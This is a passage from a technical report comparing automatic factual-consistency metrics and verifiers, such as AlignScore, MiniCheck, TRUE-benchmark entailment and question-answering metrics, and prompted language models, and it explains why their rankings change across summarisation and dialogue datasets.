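Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *FALSESUM*, generated false summaries with errors meant to resemble those of real summarisers. They removed phrases from human-written summaries and trained a language model to restore them from a shuffled list of phrases. To generate the false summaries, they left the correct phrases off the list, so the model had to use other phrases from the article or invent something. For example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges", a fluent sentence that combines real details wrongly. In a manual check of 200 examples, 14% to 19% of the supposedly false summaries were not inconsistent.

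Utama and colleagues also tested how accurately a model could guess the labels without seeing the article. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, was right 82% of the time on FactCC's data and 69% on Falsesum's. Always guessing the more common label would be right about 50% of the time on either dataset. A metric trained on such data may partly learn to recognise odd wording instead of comparing the text with its source.

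VitaminC makes this shortcut much harder to use. It pairs Wikipedia edits that changed a fact with human-written claims that one version supports and the other refutes. For example, if an edit raised a film's reported earnings from $90 million to $110 million, the claim that the film earned over $100 million would be false under the old text and true under the new one. The claim alone doesn't determine the label, so the model has to learn to use the evidence, including small differences in it.

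People wrote the examples in ANLI (Adversarial NLI) over several rounds, trying to make the current model fail. Such examples discourage shortcuts like counting shared words. The premises are paragraphs, mostly from Wikipedia. In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020), models trained on MNLI and ANLI picked the correct summary in Falke and colleagues' data more often than the earlier models had.

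Utama and colleagues compared several of these collections by adding 100,000 examples from each to MNLI and training RoBERTa-base, a fairly small model. DocNLI is another collection with long premises, partly from news. The scores are averages over four sets of news summaries, measured by balanced accuracy on three and by the share of correct first choices on Falke and colleagues' data.

| Training data | Premise at test time | Average score |
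|---|---|---:|
| MNLI | Whole article | 51.4 |
| MNLI + ANLI | Whole article | 53.2 |
| MNLI + DocNLI | Whole article | 55.4 |
| MNLI | Article split up | 66.6 |
| MNLI + FactCC | Whole article | 69.0 |
| MNLI + Falsesum | Whole article | 74.2 |

ANLI and DocNLI have longer premises but helped very little, so Utama and colleagues concluded that length may not be the main problem. However, FactCC and Falsesum had an advantage because both come from CNN/DailyMail, as do most of the test summaries. Model size matters too. In *TRUE*, the T5-11B metric trained on ANLI had an average ROC AUC of 81.5 on nine datasets, while a smaller T5 trained on the same data had 76.8.

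### AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore, from 2023, is a single model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrasing and fact verification (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). Its developers converted each example into a context, a claim and a label for whether the two agree. For instance, they turned a question and its answer into a statement to check against the passage.

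RoBERTa, the model behind AlignScore, can only process a limited amount of text. AlignScore therefore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the generated text into sentences:

AlignScore(D, S) = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxₖ P(aligned | Cₖ, Sⱼ)

Cₖ is a chunk of the source, and P is the probability that the chunk supports sentence Sⱼ. This is SummaC-ZS with chunks in place of source sentences, which lets the model combine neighbouring sentences while keeping the number of comparisons manageable.

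Despite its broad training, AlignScore made mistakes on names and numbers. It gave 0.97 to a sentence that misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze", and only 0.02 to one that wrote "2000 ft" instead of "2,000 ft". Wang, Kulkarni and Qi also found faults in the training data. A language model had filled gaps in passages to produce false answers, but many of these were the same as the correct answers or close to them. They cleaned the data, kept about a tenth of it, switched to another base model and added examples with altered names and numbers. The average ROC AUC over four benchmarks rose from 79.6 to 83.1.

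MiniCheck scores one claim at a time. Its input is a document and a sentence, its output is a number from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means "supported". If there are several documents, one that supports the claim is enough. Long documents follow the same rule as in AlignScore, which Godbole and Jia write as:

A(d, c) = maxₖ A(dₖ, c)

Here c is the claim, d is the document and each dₖ is a chunk of complete sentences. MiniCheck-FT5 can take about 500 tokens of the document as input.

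Tang and colleagues designed MiniCheck's training data to require combining information across sentences. In one of their two methods, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into single facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when taken together. For the fact that a bridge opened in March, the sentences might be "The bridge opened two months after the tunnel" and "The tunnel opened in January." GPT-4 then works all the sentences into a document. Leaving one out produces a second document that no longer supports the claim. The other method starts from real documents, removes one sentence at a time and uses GPT-4 to check which facts still have support.

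The two methods produced only 14,000 examples, which Tang and colleagues combined with 21,000 from ANLI. MiniCheck-FT5 had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore. Without the new examples, its accuracy fell to 59.9%. The labels in this training data contain errors too. When three of the researchers labelled 80 examples and settled their disagreements, the automatic labels matched about 79% of the agreed labels. The researchers' first labels matched 85% to 88%, so some of the examples were difficult for people as well.

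### Prompted language models

A general language model can check a claim without special training. The prompt contains the source, the claim and instructions, and the model replies with a verdict. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% on LLM-AggreFact this way, slightly above MiniCheck-FT5. Checking the roughly 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5, at 2024 prices. A later, larger model in the series, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, averaged 77.4% in Godbole and Jia's tests, against 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo.

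The prompt partly determines what counts as consistent. *RankJudge* (2026), a method for generating tests of language-model judges, includes a prompt for extracting one to five factual claims from each of an assistant's replies and marking each claim as grounded or not. Reasonable inferences that combine several statements count as grounded. The prompt excludes small talk and hedges. It also excludes negative claims such as "X is not Y" unless the reference text directly contradicts them, so an invented negative claim can go unchecked if the reference text doesn't mention its subject. With a stricter prompt, the same model could give the opposite verdict on the same reply.

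A verifier that answers only yes or no gives the developer no threshold to adjust. If the developer has access to the model's probabilities, the verdict can include a measure of certainty. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses the difference between the log-probabilities of the possible verdicts. For example, probabilities of 0.80 for "supported" and 0.20 for "unsupported" give a difference of 1.39, while 0.55 and 0.45 give the same verdict with a difference of only 0.20. The method also measures how consistent the model's reasoning is.

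Prompting remains the usual approach in research. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (September 2026) lists GPT, Llama, Qwen and Gemini models as common verifiers, mostly prompted with instructions and at most a few examples. It compares GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several open models with a specially trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. These models are small or older, so the results may not apply to the strongest models available in late 2026.

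Like most trained metrics, MiniCheck doesn't show which part of a claim is wrong or which passage its score is based on. *InFi-Check* (2026) addresses this with training data that include the source sentences supporting each claim. Language models write the claims and find the supporting sentences.

### Facts spread across several sentences

Suppose a summary of the bridge article read "The council approved a £4 million bridge." The summary is consistent, but no single sentence of the article entails it. The first sentence doesn't give the price, and the second gives the price without identifying what "it" is. SummaC-ZS would probably give this summary a low score. Laban and colleagues recognised the problem and tried pairs of neighbouring sentences as premises, but the table above shows gains of less than a point. The facts a summary combines may also be far apart in the article.

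*Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) also found it useful to divide long premises into segments and combine the results. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) builds a premise for each summary sentence instead. It ranks the article's sentences by how strongly each entails the summary sentence, then adds them to the premise one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The premise can then include sentences that are far apart in the article. However, a sentence like "It will cost £4 million" may rank low because it means little on its own.

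Chunking solves the problem only when one chunk contains all the evidence. If the approval were in one chunk and the price in another, the highest score would come from a chunk with only half the evidence. Godbole and Jia confirmed that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepts fewer claims when it works with chunks. Taking the highest score can also cause false acceptances. If one chunk supports a claim and a later one corrects it, the correction has no effect on the score.

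Checking each sentence of the generated text separately causes the same problem, since a sentence that starts with "she" depends on the one before it. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite such sentences to make sense alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but GPT-4's average stayed at 75.3% and MiniCheck-FT5's fell slightly to 74.1%. They suggested that the models can often infer the missing context, particularly when the claim and the source share a subject.

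### Opinions treated as claims

An NLI model tests every part of the hypothesis for entailment, including personal remarks. One chatbot reply in *TRUE* begins "I've never heard of stamps" and then correctly explains the word "philately". The passage can't entail the opening remark, so the NLI label for the whole reply is neutral and the entailment score should be low. But the definition of factual consistency excludes such remarks, so the reply is consistent. Honovich and colleagues examined 62 dialogue replies that at least one of the three best metrics had misjudged, and found this problem in ten.

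Averaging over sentences does not help when the remark and the fact share a sentence, as they do here. Honovich and colleagues suggest removing personal statements before scoring. A prompted model can ignore them during scoring if its instructions say to, as those in *RankJudge* do for small talk. The model must still judge where opinion ends, since "I love that it was invented in the 60's" contains a feeling and a checkable date.

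### Minimum or mean

SummaC and AlignScore average their sentence scores, so, like question-answering metrics, they can give a fairly high score to a summary that contains a false sentence. If three correct sentences each score 0.97 and a false one scores 0.04, the mean is 0.74, whereas taking the minimum would give 0.04.

When Laban and colleagues replaced the mean sentence score in SummaC-ZS with the minimum, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%. Even the maximum, which uses only the best-supported sentence, did slightly better than the minimum, at 69.1%. All three give the same score for a one-sentence summary, so the differences come entirely from longer summaries. Sentences that combine several facts regularly get wrongly low scores, which adds to the minimum's false alarms.

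MiniCheck and most prompted verifiers judge individual claims and leave the user to combine the verdicts. Requiring every claim to pass is the same as taking the minimum score, and it can also magnify the effect of missed errors. Godbole and Jia applied this rule to summaries of interviews. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by up to 12.9 percentage points, depending on the system that wrote the summaries. The error reached 29.8 points for the share of summaries with at least one such sentence, because a whole summary can pass when the verifier misses a single unsupported sentence.

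Tang and colleagues tried the same rule within sentences by splitting each claim into single facts and requiring support for all of them. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and AlignScore gained 1.1, but MiniCheck-FT5 lost 1.4 and SummaC-Conv lost 3.3. The extra checks also made the process two to four times as expensive, so the team advised against splitting claims unless it clearly improves accuracy.

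## How the ranking of metrics changes from dataset to dataset

In 2022, Honovich and colleagues tested 12 metrics on the 11 datasets in TRUE. Their main comparison covers nine of them. Q² and QuestEval use question answering. SummaC-ZS, FactCC and the T5-11B model trained on ANLI ("ANLI" below) are entailment metrics. The other four are general measures of how well two texts match:

- *F1* is the word overlap between the whole generated text and the whole grounding text.
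- *BERTScore* matches each word of the generated text with the most similar word in the source, using a language model's numerical representation of each word.
- *BLEURT* is a BERT model trained on human ratings of generated text.
- *BARTScore* is based on the probability that the language model BART assigns to the generated text, given the source.

The table shows ROC AUC, multiplied by 100, on the development sets. The best single metric in each row is in bold, and the last column shows an ensemble that averages the scores of Q², ANLI and SummaC-ZS.

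| Dataset | Q² | ANLI | SummaC-ZS | QuestEval | FactCC | F1 | BLEURT | BARTScore | BERTScore | Ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FRANK | 87.8 | **89.4** | 89.1 | 84.0 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 82.8 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 91.2 |
| SummEval | 78.8 | 80.5 | **81.7** | 70.1 | 75.9 | 61.4 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 82.9 |
| MNBM | 68.7 | **77.9** | 71.3 | 65.3 | 59.4 | 46.2 | 64.5 | 60.9 | 62.8 | 76.6 |
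| QAGS-CNNDM | **83.5** | 82.1 | 80.9 | 64.2 | 76.4 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 80.9 | 69.1 | 87.7 |
| QAGS-XSum | 70.9 | **83.8** | 78.1 | 56.3 | 64.9 | 51.1 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 49.5 | 84.8 |
| BEGIN | 79.7 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.3 | **87.9** | 86.2 |
| Q² | **80.9** | 72.7 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 63.7 | 65.9 | 72.4 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 82.8 |
| DialFact | **86.1** | 77.7 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 55.3 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 65.6 | 64.2 | 90.4 |
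| PAWS | **89.7** | 86.4 | 88.2 | 69.2 | 64.0 | 51.1 | 68.3 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 91.2 |
| FEVER | 88.4 | **93.2** | (93.2) | 72.6 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 59.5 | 64.1 | 63.3 | 94.7 |
| VitaminC | 81.4 | **88.3** | (97.9) | 66.5 | 56.3 | 61.4 | 61.8 | 63.2 | 62.5 | 96.1 |
| Average of first nine | 80.7 | **81.5** | 81.4 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 86.0 |

The averages leave out FEVER and VitaminC because the model in SummaC-ZS was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER.

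ANLI beats Q² on QAGS-XSum (83.8 to 70.9) but loses to it on DialFact (77.7 to 86.1). QuestEval is close to chance on QAGS-XSum (56.3) but beats both on BEGIN (84.1). BERTScore ranks last on QAGS-XSum (49.5) and first on BEGIN (87.9), so a developer who tested only on BEGIN would pick a metric that does no better than chance on the QAGS-XSum summaries.

ANLI and Q² nearly swap average scores between summarisation and dialogue. ANLI averages 82.7 on the five summarisation datasets and 77.7 on the three dialogue datasets, while Q² averages 77.9 and 82.2.

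### How similar the rankings are

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations below are this report's own calculations from the table in *TRUE*. The nine single metrics are ranked within each row, and tied metrics share the average of their ranks.

| Datasets | Rank correlation |
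|---|---:|
| Q² and DialFact (both dialogue) | 0.93 |
| QAGS-CNNDM and QAGS-XSum (both summarisation) | 0.74 |
| SummEval and MNBM (both summarisation) | 0.72 |
| QAGS-XSum and DialFact | 0.65 |
| DialFact and BEGIN (both dialogue) | −0.34 |
| QAGS-XSum and BEGIN | −0.76 |

BEGIN stands out more than dialogue in general does. Its ranking of metrics correlates negatively with the ranking on every other summarisation and dialogue dataset in TRUE, including the two other sets of chatbot replies. ANLI, SummaC-ZS and Q² hold the top three places on QAGS-XSum but fall to sixth, seventh and eighth on BEGIN, in the same order. The correlation is negative because simple similarity measures overtake them. Consistent replies in BEGIN share far more words with their source than inconsistent ones do, which is unusual among these datasets.

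In the dialogue part of the *HaluEval* collection, a model wrote the hallucinated replies to be plausible. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) treats high word overlap with the source as a sign of hallucination rather than consistency on this data, and the ensemble it tests relies almost entirely on an entailment model for dialogue.

Even with a correlation of 0.74, a metric's rank can change greatly. BARTScore ties for third place on QAGS-CNNDM with 80.9 but drops to seventh on QAGS-XSum with 53.8, although the same team collected both sets of labels.

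### Which differences are larger than chance

Honovich and colleagues tested whether the best metric on each dataset reliably beat the runner-up. They used bootstrap resampling, which recalculates the scores on many new samples drawn from the dataset with repeats allowed. The winner's lead was significant on six datasets. ANLI won on MNBM, FEVER and VitaminC, and Q² won on DialFact, PAWS and its own dataset. ANLI's lead on MNBM and Q²'s lead on DialFact were both significant at the 1% level, so small samples don't explain why the order of these two metrics changes between those datasets.

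Whether a metric's lead is significant depends heavily on the size of the dataset. A lead of 1.5 points was significant on PAWS, which has 8,000 pairs, but ANLI's lead of 5.7 points over SummaC-ZS was not significant on QAGS-XSum, which has 239 summaries. MNBM was the only summarisation dataset with a significant winner.

The overall order of the top three metrics changes easily. ANLI's average is 0.1 points above SummaC-ZS's and 0.8 above Q²'s. Without QAGS-XSum, Q² would come first with 81.9, followed by SummaC-ZS with 81.8 and ANLI with 81.2. Five of the datasets also have separate test sets, where BERTScore again led on BEGIN and Q² on DialFact. Without VitaminC, the test averages were 86.2 for SummaC-ZS, 85.2 for Q² and 83.8 for ANLI, which had the best development average.

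### What the ensemble shows

Averaging the three best metrics' scores for each text raised the average ROC AUC to 86.0, 4.5 points above ANLI alone. This suggests that the metrics often fail on different texts, since averaging would change little if they all failed on the same ones.

Comparing pairs of metrics helps to separate the benefit of combining different designs from the general benefit of averaging. ANLI and SummaC-ZS, both entailment metrics, average 83.8 when combined. Q², a question-answering metric, has the lowest average of the three on its own, but pairing it with ANLI gives 84.7 and pairing it with SummaC-ZS gives 84.9. So even two metrics of the same type complement each other, and replacing one of them with a question-answering metric adds about another point.

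Honovich and colleagues also examined 25,761 texts that the ensemble classified correctly but at least one of its metrics got wrong. Only one metric was wrong in 85.2% of these cases, and two were wrong in 14.6%. In 47 of the 100 cases they read, a single metric had failed with a score close to its threshold, and in 36 a single metric was far off. Averaging therefore corrects some serious errors as well as some near misses. Most texts in TRUE are short claims about Wikipedia passages, so these probably make up most of the 25,761 cases.

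The ensemble doesn't score highest on every dataset. On MNBM it scores 76.6, below ANLI's 77.9, because its other two metrics are much weaker there. On BEGIN, plain word overlap beats it by 0.2 points.

### SummaC and QAFactEval: opposite results on one benchmark

Two studies tested metrics on the SummaC benchmark and reached opposite conclusions about which type works best. Laban and colleagues found that the best entailment metric beat the best question-answering metric by five points, but Fabbri and colleagues found that a question-answering metric beat every entailment metric. The table shows average balanced accuracy over the benchmark's six collections of news summaries. *DAE* is an entailment metric that checks grammatical relations between words instead of whole sentences.

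| Metric | Laban and colleagues | Fabbri and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| QAFactEval | – | 77.8 |
| Model trained on MNLI | 61.3 | 75.7 |
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| SummaC-ZS | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| DAE | 64.2 | 72.7 |
| FactCC | 62.8 | 70.4 |
| QuestEval | 69.4 | 68.2 |

Question answering won the later comparison because QAFactEval had joined it. QuestEval trails both SummaC metrics in each column.

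The MNLI row covers two different methods with nearly the same name. Laban and colleagues gave their model the whole article and the whole summary, and the metric ranked well below QuestEval. Fabbri and colleagues compared single sentences, as SummaC-ZS does, and their version ranked just above SummaC-Conv.

The labels also differed in Polytope, one of the six collections. Laban and colleagues counted summaries with omitted or added content as inconsistent. Fabbri and colleagues relabelled them as consistent because most are accurate and copied from the article. QuestEval scored higher than SummaC-ZS on the original version (70.3 to 62.0) but lower on the new one (73.1 to 81.5).

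On the other five collections, SummaC-Conv averages 76.8 in Laban and colleagues' results and 73.9 in Fabbri and colleagues'. QAFactEval averages 77.4, so it leads by 0.6 points using the first score and 3.5 using the second. Fabbri and colleagues retrained SummaC-Conv's final layer on 50,000 artificial examples instead of 10,000, which may have lowered its score. But SummaC-ZS, which has no such layer, also dropped, from 74.1 to 71.1, so something else in the set-up must have changed too.

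Rankings also change within Fabbri and colleagues' results, even though every text is a news summary. A model trained on DocNLI has the highest score of any metric on Polytope, at 84.7, and the lowest on the collection by Falke and colleagues, at 49.6. A version of BERTScore built on an MNLI model ranks first on the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues and last on Polytope.

QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv complement each other, as the metrics in TRUE do. Fabbri and colleagues' combination of the two scored 78.3 when trained on artificial data and 79.5 when trained on the benchmark's human-labelled validation data.

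### Design and model size

Many of these comparisons are between metrics that differ in both design and underlying model. TRUE's version of Q² runs on T5-11B (11 billion parameters), while QuestEval uses versions of T5-base (220 million). Q²'s lead of more than nine points over QuestEval therefore doesn't show that its design is better.

Honovich and colleagues tested how model size affects three metrics by replacing each metric's model with a smaller one. ANLI lost 4.7 points, BLEURT 3.7 and BERTScore 1.3. With the smaller model, ANLI would rank third, behind SummaC-ZS and Q². SummaC-ZS matches the full-size ANLI metric with a far smaller model, though training on VitaminC may contribute as much to this result as its sentence-by-sentence design.

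Fabbri and colleagues tested QAFactEval's components and found that model size matters for some and hardly at all for others. A smaller question-answering model lowered the score by only 0.5 points, from 77.5 to 77.0. The base version of the MixQG question generator scored 75.1 and the large version 74.9. The choice of model mattered much more for LERC, which learns from human judgements how to compare answers. The original LERC, built on BERT-base, scored 71.8, practically the same as word overlap (71.7), while a version built on RoBERTa-large scored 77.3.

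TRUE runs both ANLI and Q² on T5-11B, which allows a fairer comparison of their designs. Their order still reverses between MNBM and DialFact, so model size can't explain that change. Training data could be a cause as well as design, since Q² also needs models trained to write and answer questions.

### Current verifiers

The systems now at the top of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard have much closer scores than the metrics in TRUE. Most are *decision models*, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the balanced accuracy of the six published systems with the highest averages as of 15 November 2026.

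| Dataset | nimble-v4-max | Clef | Decider v1.2 | Jev 1.13.0 | d1-ultra | nimble-v4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AggreFact-CNN | 67.6 | 67.3 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 63.9 | **67.8** |
| AggreFact-XSum | **78.6** | 75.7 | 77.9 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 73.3 | **75.3** | 72.4 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 82.4 | 81.1 | 80.3 | **83.7** | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| WiCE | **87.1** | 85.8 | **87.1** | 83.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
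| REVEAL | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 90.9 | **91.6** | 88.6 |
| ClaimVerify | 75.9 | **78.6** | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 71.4 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 80.2 | **80.8** | 78.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| ExpertQA | 60.4 | 59.0 | **60.6** | 59.9 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| LFQA | 89.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | **89.2** | 87.9 | 82.7 |
| RAGTruth | **90.5** | 87.3 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| Average | **79.5** | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 77.8 |

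Each of the six systems is best, or ties for best, on at least one dataset. Nimble-v4 has the lowest average but leads on AggreFact-CNN. The correlation between the systems' rankings is 0.49 for the two sets of news summaries, AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-XSum, and −0.71 for AggreFact-XSum and the interview summaries in TofuEval-MediaSum.

The correlation of −0.71 is weak evidence of a real reversal. Two random orders of six systems would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, about 14% of the time. All six systems also have similar averages, so one that is ahead on some datasets has to be behind on others. Fixed thresholds may also contribute to the changes in ranking. The maintainers of LLM-AggreFact note that users could tune the threshold for each dataset, although frontier models gain little from it. Thresholds can't explain the reversals in TRUE, because it uses ROC AUC,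 which doesn't depend on a threshold.

Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, combines answers from three models and is a commercial product of their company. It averages 79.51 (95% confidence interval 78.47 to 80.53). That interval is wider than the one-point spread of the top five published systems. GauntletScore scores 76.45 on AggreFact-CNN, about nine points above the best of the six systems in the table, but it scores below all six on WiCE and AggreFact-XSum. The interval for its AggreFact-CNN score runs from 69.8 to 83.0 because that dataset has only 57 unsupported claims.

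Small samples make results on individual datasets even less reliable. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims, 45 from each LLM-AggreFact dataset. Their averages were nearly equal, at 73.3 and 73.8. Jev scored higher on six datasets, including ExpertQA (60.5 to 46.1), and Astra on five, including AggreFact-CNN (68.8 to 48.7). But the AggreFact-CNN sample had only seven unsupported claims, and the scores imply that Astra caught three of them and Jev none. Catching one would have raised Jev's score on that dataset by seven points.

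Larger reversals appear when the comparison includes a wider range of systems. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested verifiers on three existing sets of summaries and on FaithBench, which has ten summaries by different language models for each of 75 articles. These are some of the balanced accuracies when the verifier judged each summary as a whole:

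| Verifier | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval-MeetingBank | FaithBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini-high | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 58.3 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.5 | 62.9 | 55.3 | 60.9 |

Llama-3.1 8B ranks last of these six on the first three datasets but third on FaithBench, ahead of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which beat it by 24 points on AggreFact. Llama's prompt differed from the one used for the other three prompted models. With their prompt, it scored only 51.3 on FaithBench.

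How FaithBench was built also affects the ranking. It uses articles whose summaries had caused the most disagreement among a group of detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o with the prompt used here. This puts those two at a disadvantage compared with verifiers outside the group.

Splitting the summaries into claims changed the ranking again. On FaithBench, it raised HHEM-2.1-Open from 52.6 to 66.7 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B from 55.7 to 60.1, which put HHEM ahead. On AggreFact, it lowered both scores.

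In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five decision models and the generative model GPT-6 Sol on 9,852 texts with five kinds of error. This was enough data to show that current decision models also differ by more than chance. GPT-6 Luna, one of the decision models, was the best of the six at detecting invented facts, with a balanced accuracy of 82.7. It was the worst at detecting content that conflicts with a source or lacks support in it, scoring 64.0, while Perplexity's Decider, Jev and GPT-6 Sol all scored between 82.5 and 82.7. Only the second task measures factual consistency as this report defines it, so the contrast is between related tasks.

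All the texts for that task came from RAGTruth, which is also in LLM-AggreFact. On the leaderboard, where the claims are mostly single sentences, Clef scores 87.3 on RAGTruth and Jev 87.0. In Liu and colleagues' test, which used whole responses, Clef scored 68.2 and Jev 82.5. Two verifiers that scored almost the same on one version of a dataset were 14 points apart on another, though different prompts or model versions may account for part of this gap.

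## Why the order changes between summarisation datasets

Fabbri and colleagues tested metrics only on news summaries, yet one model came first on one collection and last on another. News summaries differ in how much they copy from the article, how long the article is, which system wrote them and what kinds of error they contain. Most datasets differ in several of these ways at once, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence of what changes the order. Researchers can isolate a cause by adding known errors to correct texts, but such errors may not resemble the ones summarisers make.

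### Copying and rephrasing

A similarity measure can only detect inconsistency if inconsistent summaries resemble the article less than consistent ones do. *TRUE* gives the average word overlap with the article (F1, from 0 to 1) for each class:

| Dataset | Articles | Consistent summaries | Inconsistent summaries |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail | 0.282 | 0.244 |
| QAGS-CNNDM | CNN/DailyMail | 0.281 | 0.249 |
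| QAGS-XSum | XSum | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| MNBM | XSum | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| FRANK | Both | 0.165 | 0.103 |

In the two XSum datasets, the difference in word overlap between correct and incorrect summaries is close to zero, because a summary that rephrases everything shares few words with the article either way. This helps explain why BARTScore does well on QAGS-CNNDM but little better than chance on QAGS-XSum, where the entailment model trained on ANLI scores highest.

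FRANK has the largest difference, perhaps because it mixes the two collections. XSum summaries are short, which lowers their overlap with a whole article. If FRANK's XSum summaries are also inconsistent more often, as they are in MNBM, a metric can score well partly by separating the two collections. Word overlap alone has a ROC AUC of 76.1 on FRANK and at most 63.8 on the other four datasets.

Newer verifiers also depend on word overlap with the source. Godbole and Jia sorted claims into five groups by the share of their two-word sequences that occur in the source. In the group with the most overlap, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers. In the group with the least overlap, they rejected many claims that the source supports.

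CNN/DailyMail mainly tests whether a metric wrongly accepts inconsistent summaries, while XSum mainly tests whether it wrongly rejects consistent ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 69.5% of the inconsistent summaries in AggreFact-CNN but only 25.3% of those in AggreFact-XSum. It rejected 6.0% of the consistent summaries in AggreFact-CNN and 28.4% of those in AggreFact-XSum. A stricter verifier would gain more on AggreFact-CNN and lose more on AggreFact-XSum.

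Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how well surface features predict the human labels on their own. They trained a small neural network on six features:

- overlap in two-word sequences;
- the share of the summary's names that occur in the source;
- the similarity of its sentences to source sentences;
- the share of new words;
- the share of new sentences;
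- the length of the source relative to the summary.

The training texts came mostly from older summarisers and the test texts from newer datasets. Ramprasad and Wallace called a test item easy if the network was confident and right, hard if it was confident and wrong, and medium otherwise.

Every metric did best on the easy items. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv got much worse on the medium ones, while AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini declined less. All the metrics did poorly on the hard items. The order on a dataset may therefore depend on how many of its items can be classified from surface features alone. The network had no access to the metrics' scores, so this doesn't prove that the metrics use the same features as the network. Wrong labels could also explain part of the drop, because an accurate summary that copies heavily from its source but is labelled "inconsistent" would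 probably count as hard.

### Source length

Honovich and colleagues tested the effect of source length by pooling all the datasets in TRUE except VitaminC, dividing the texts into six groups by source length and sampling 1,000 from each. The three best metrics, including SummaC-ZS, which splits its input into sentences, all did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens. But Q² and the ANLI metric still had a ROC AUC above 0.825 on sources of more than 500 tokens.

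This decline confounds length with task. The longest source in the dialogue datasets has 174 tokens and the longest in PAWS has 37, so the groups above 200 tokens consist almost entirely of news summaries. Among the five summarisation datasets, those with longer articles don't have lower scores. FRANK has the longest articles (median 550 tokens) and MNBM the shortest (median 287), yet all three metrics got their highest summarisation scores on FRANK and their lowest on MNBM. Other differences between these datasets clearly affect the scores more than length does.

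Godbole and Jia avoided this problem by running one verifier, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, twice on the same claims, first with the whole document as input and then with the document split into 500-word chunks. The table covers only documents longer than 500 words, and each cell gives the whole-document result followed by the chunked result.

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy | Recall on consistent texts | Recall on inconsistent texts |
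|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AggreFact-CNN | 58.4 → 60.4 | 92.3 → 83.0 | 24.4 → 37.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 69.7 → 68.8 | 74.4 → 67.8 | 65.1 → 69.9 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 72.1 → 72.0 | 91.6 → 83.8 | 52.5 → 60.2 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 77.1 → 75.8 | 90.6 → 82.0 | 63.7 → 69.6 |
| RAGTruth, CNN/DailyMail | 77.4 → 77.8 | 93.4 → 86.0 | 61.4 → 69.7 |
| RAGTruth, recent news | 78.7 → 78.4 | 94.0 → 89.5 | 63.5 → 67.3 |
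| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 85.5 → 76.9 | 84.4 → 63.3 | 86.5 → 90.6 |

Chunking made the verifier stricter on every dataset. On summaries, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, but balanced accuracy on WiCE fell by almost nine points. Chunking helped most on AggreFact-CNN, where the verifier had been missing three quarters of the errors. On the full AggreFact-CNN development set, which includes shorter articles, chunking raised the verifier's score from 62.3 to 64.5, above GPT-4 Turbo's 63.3. Chunking is meant only to make long documents fit, but it can therefore change which of two verifiers ranks higher.

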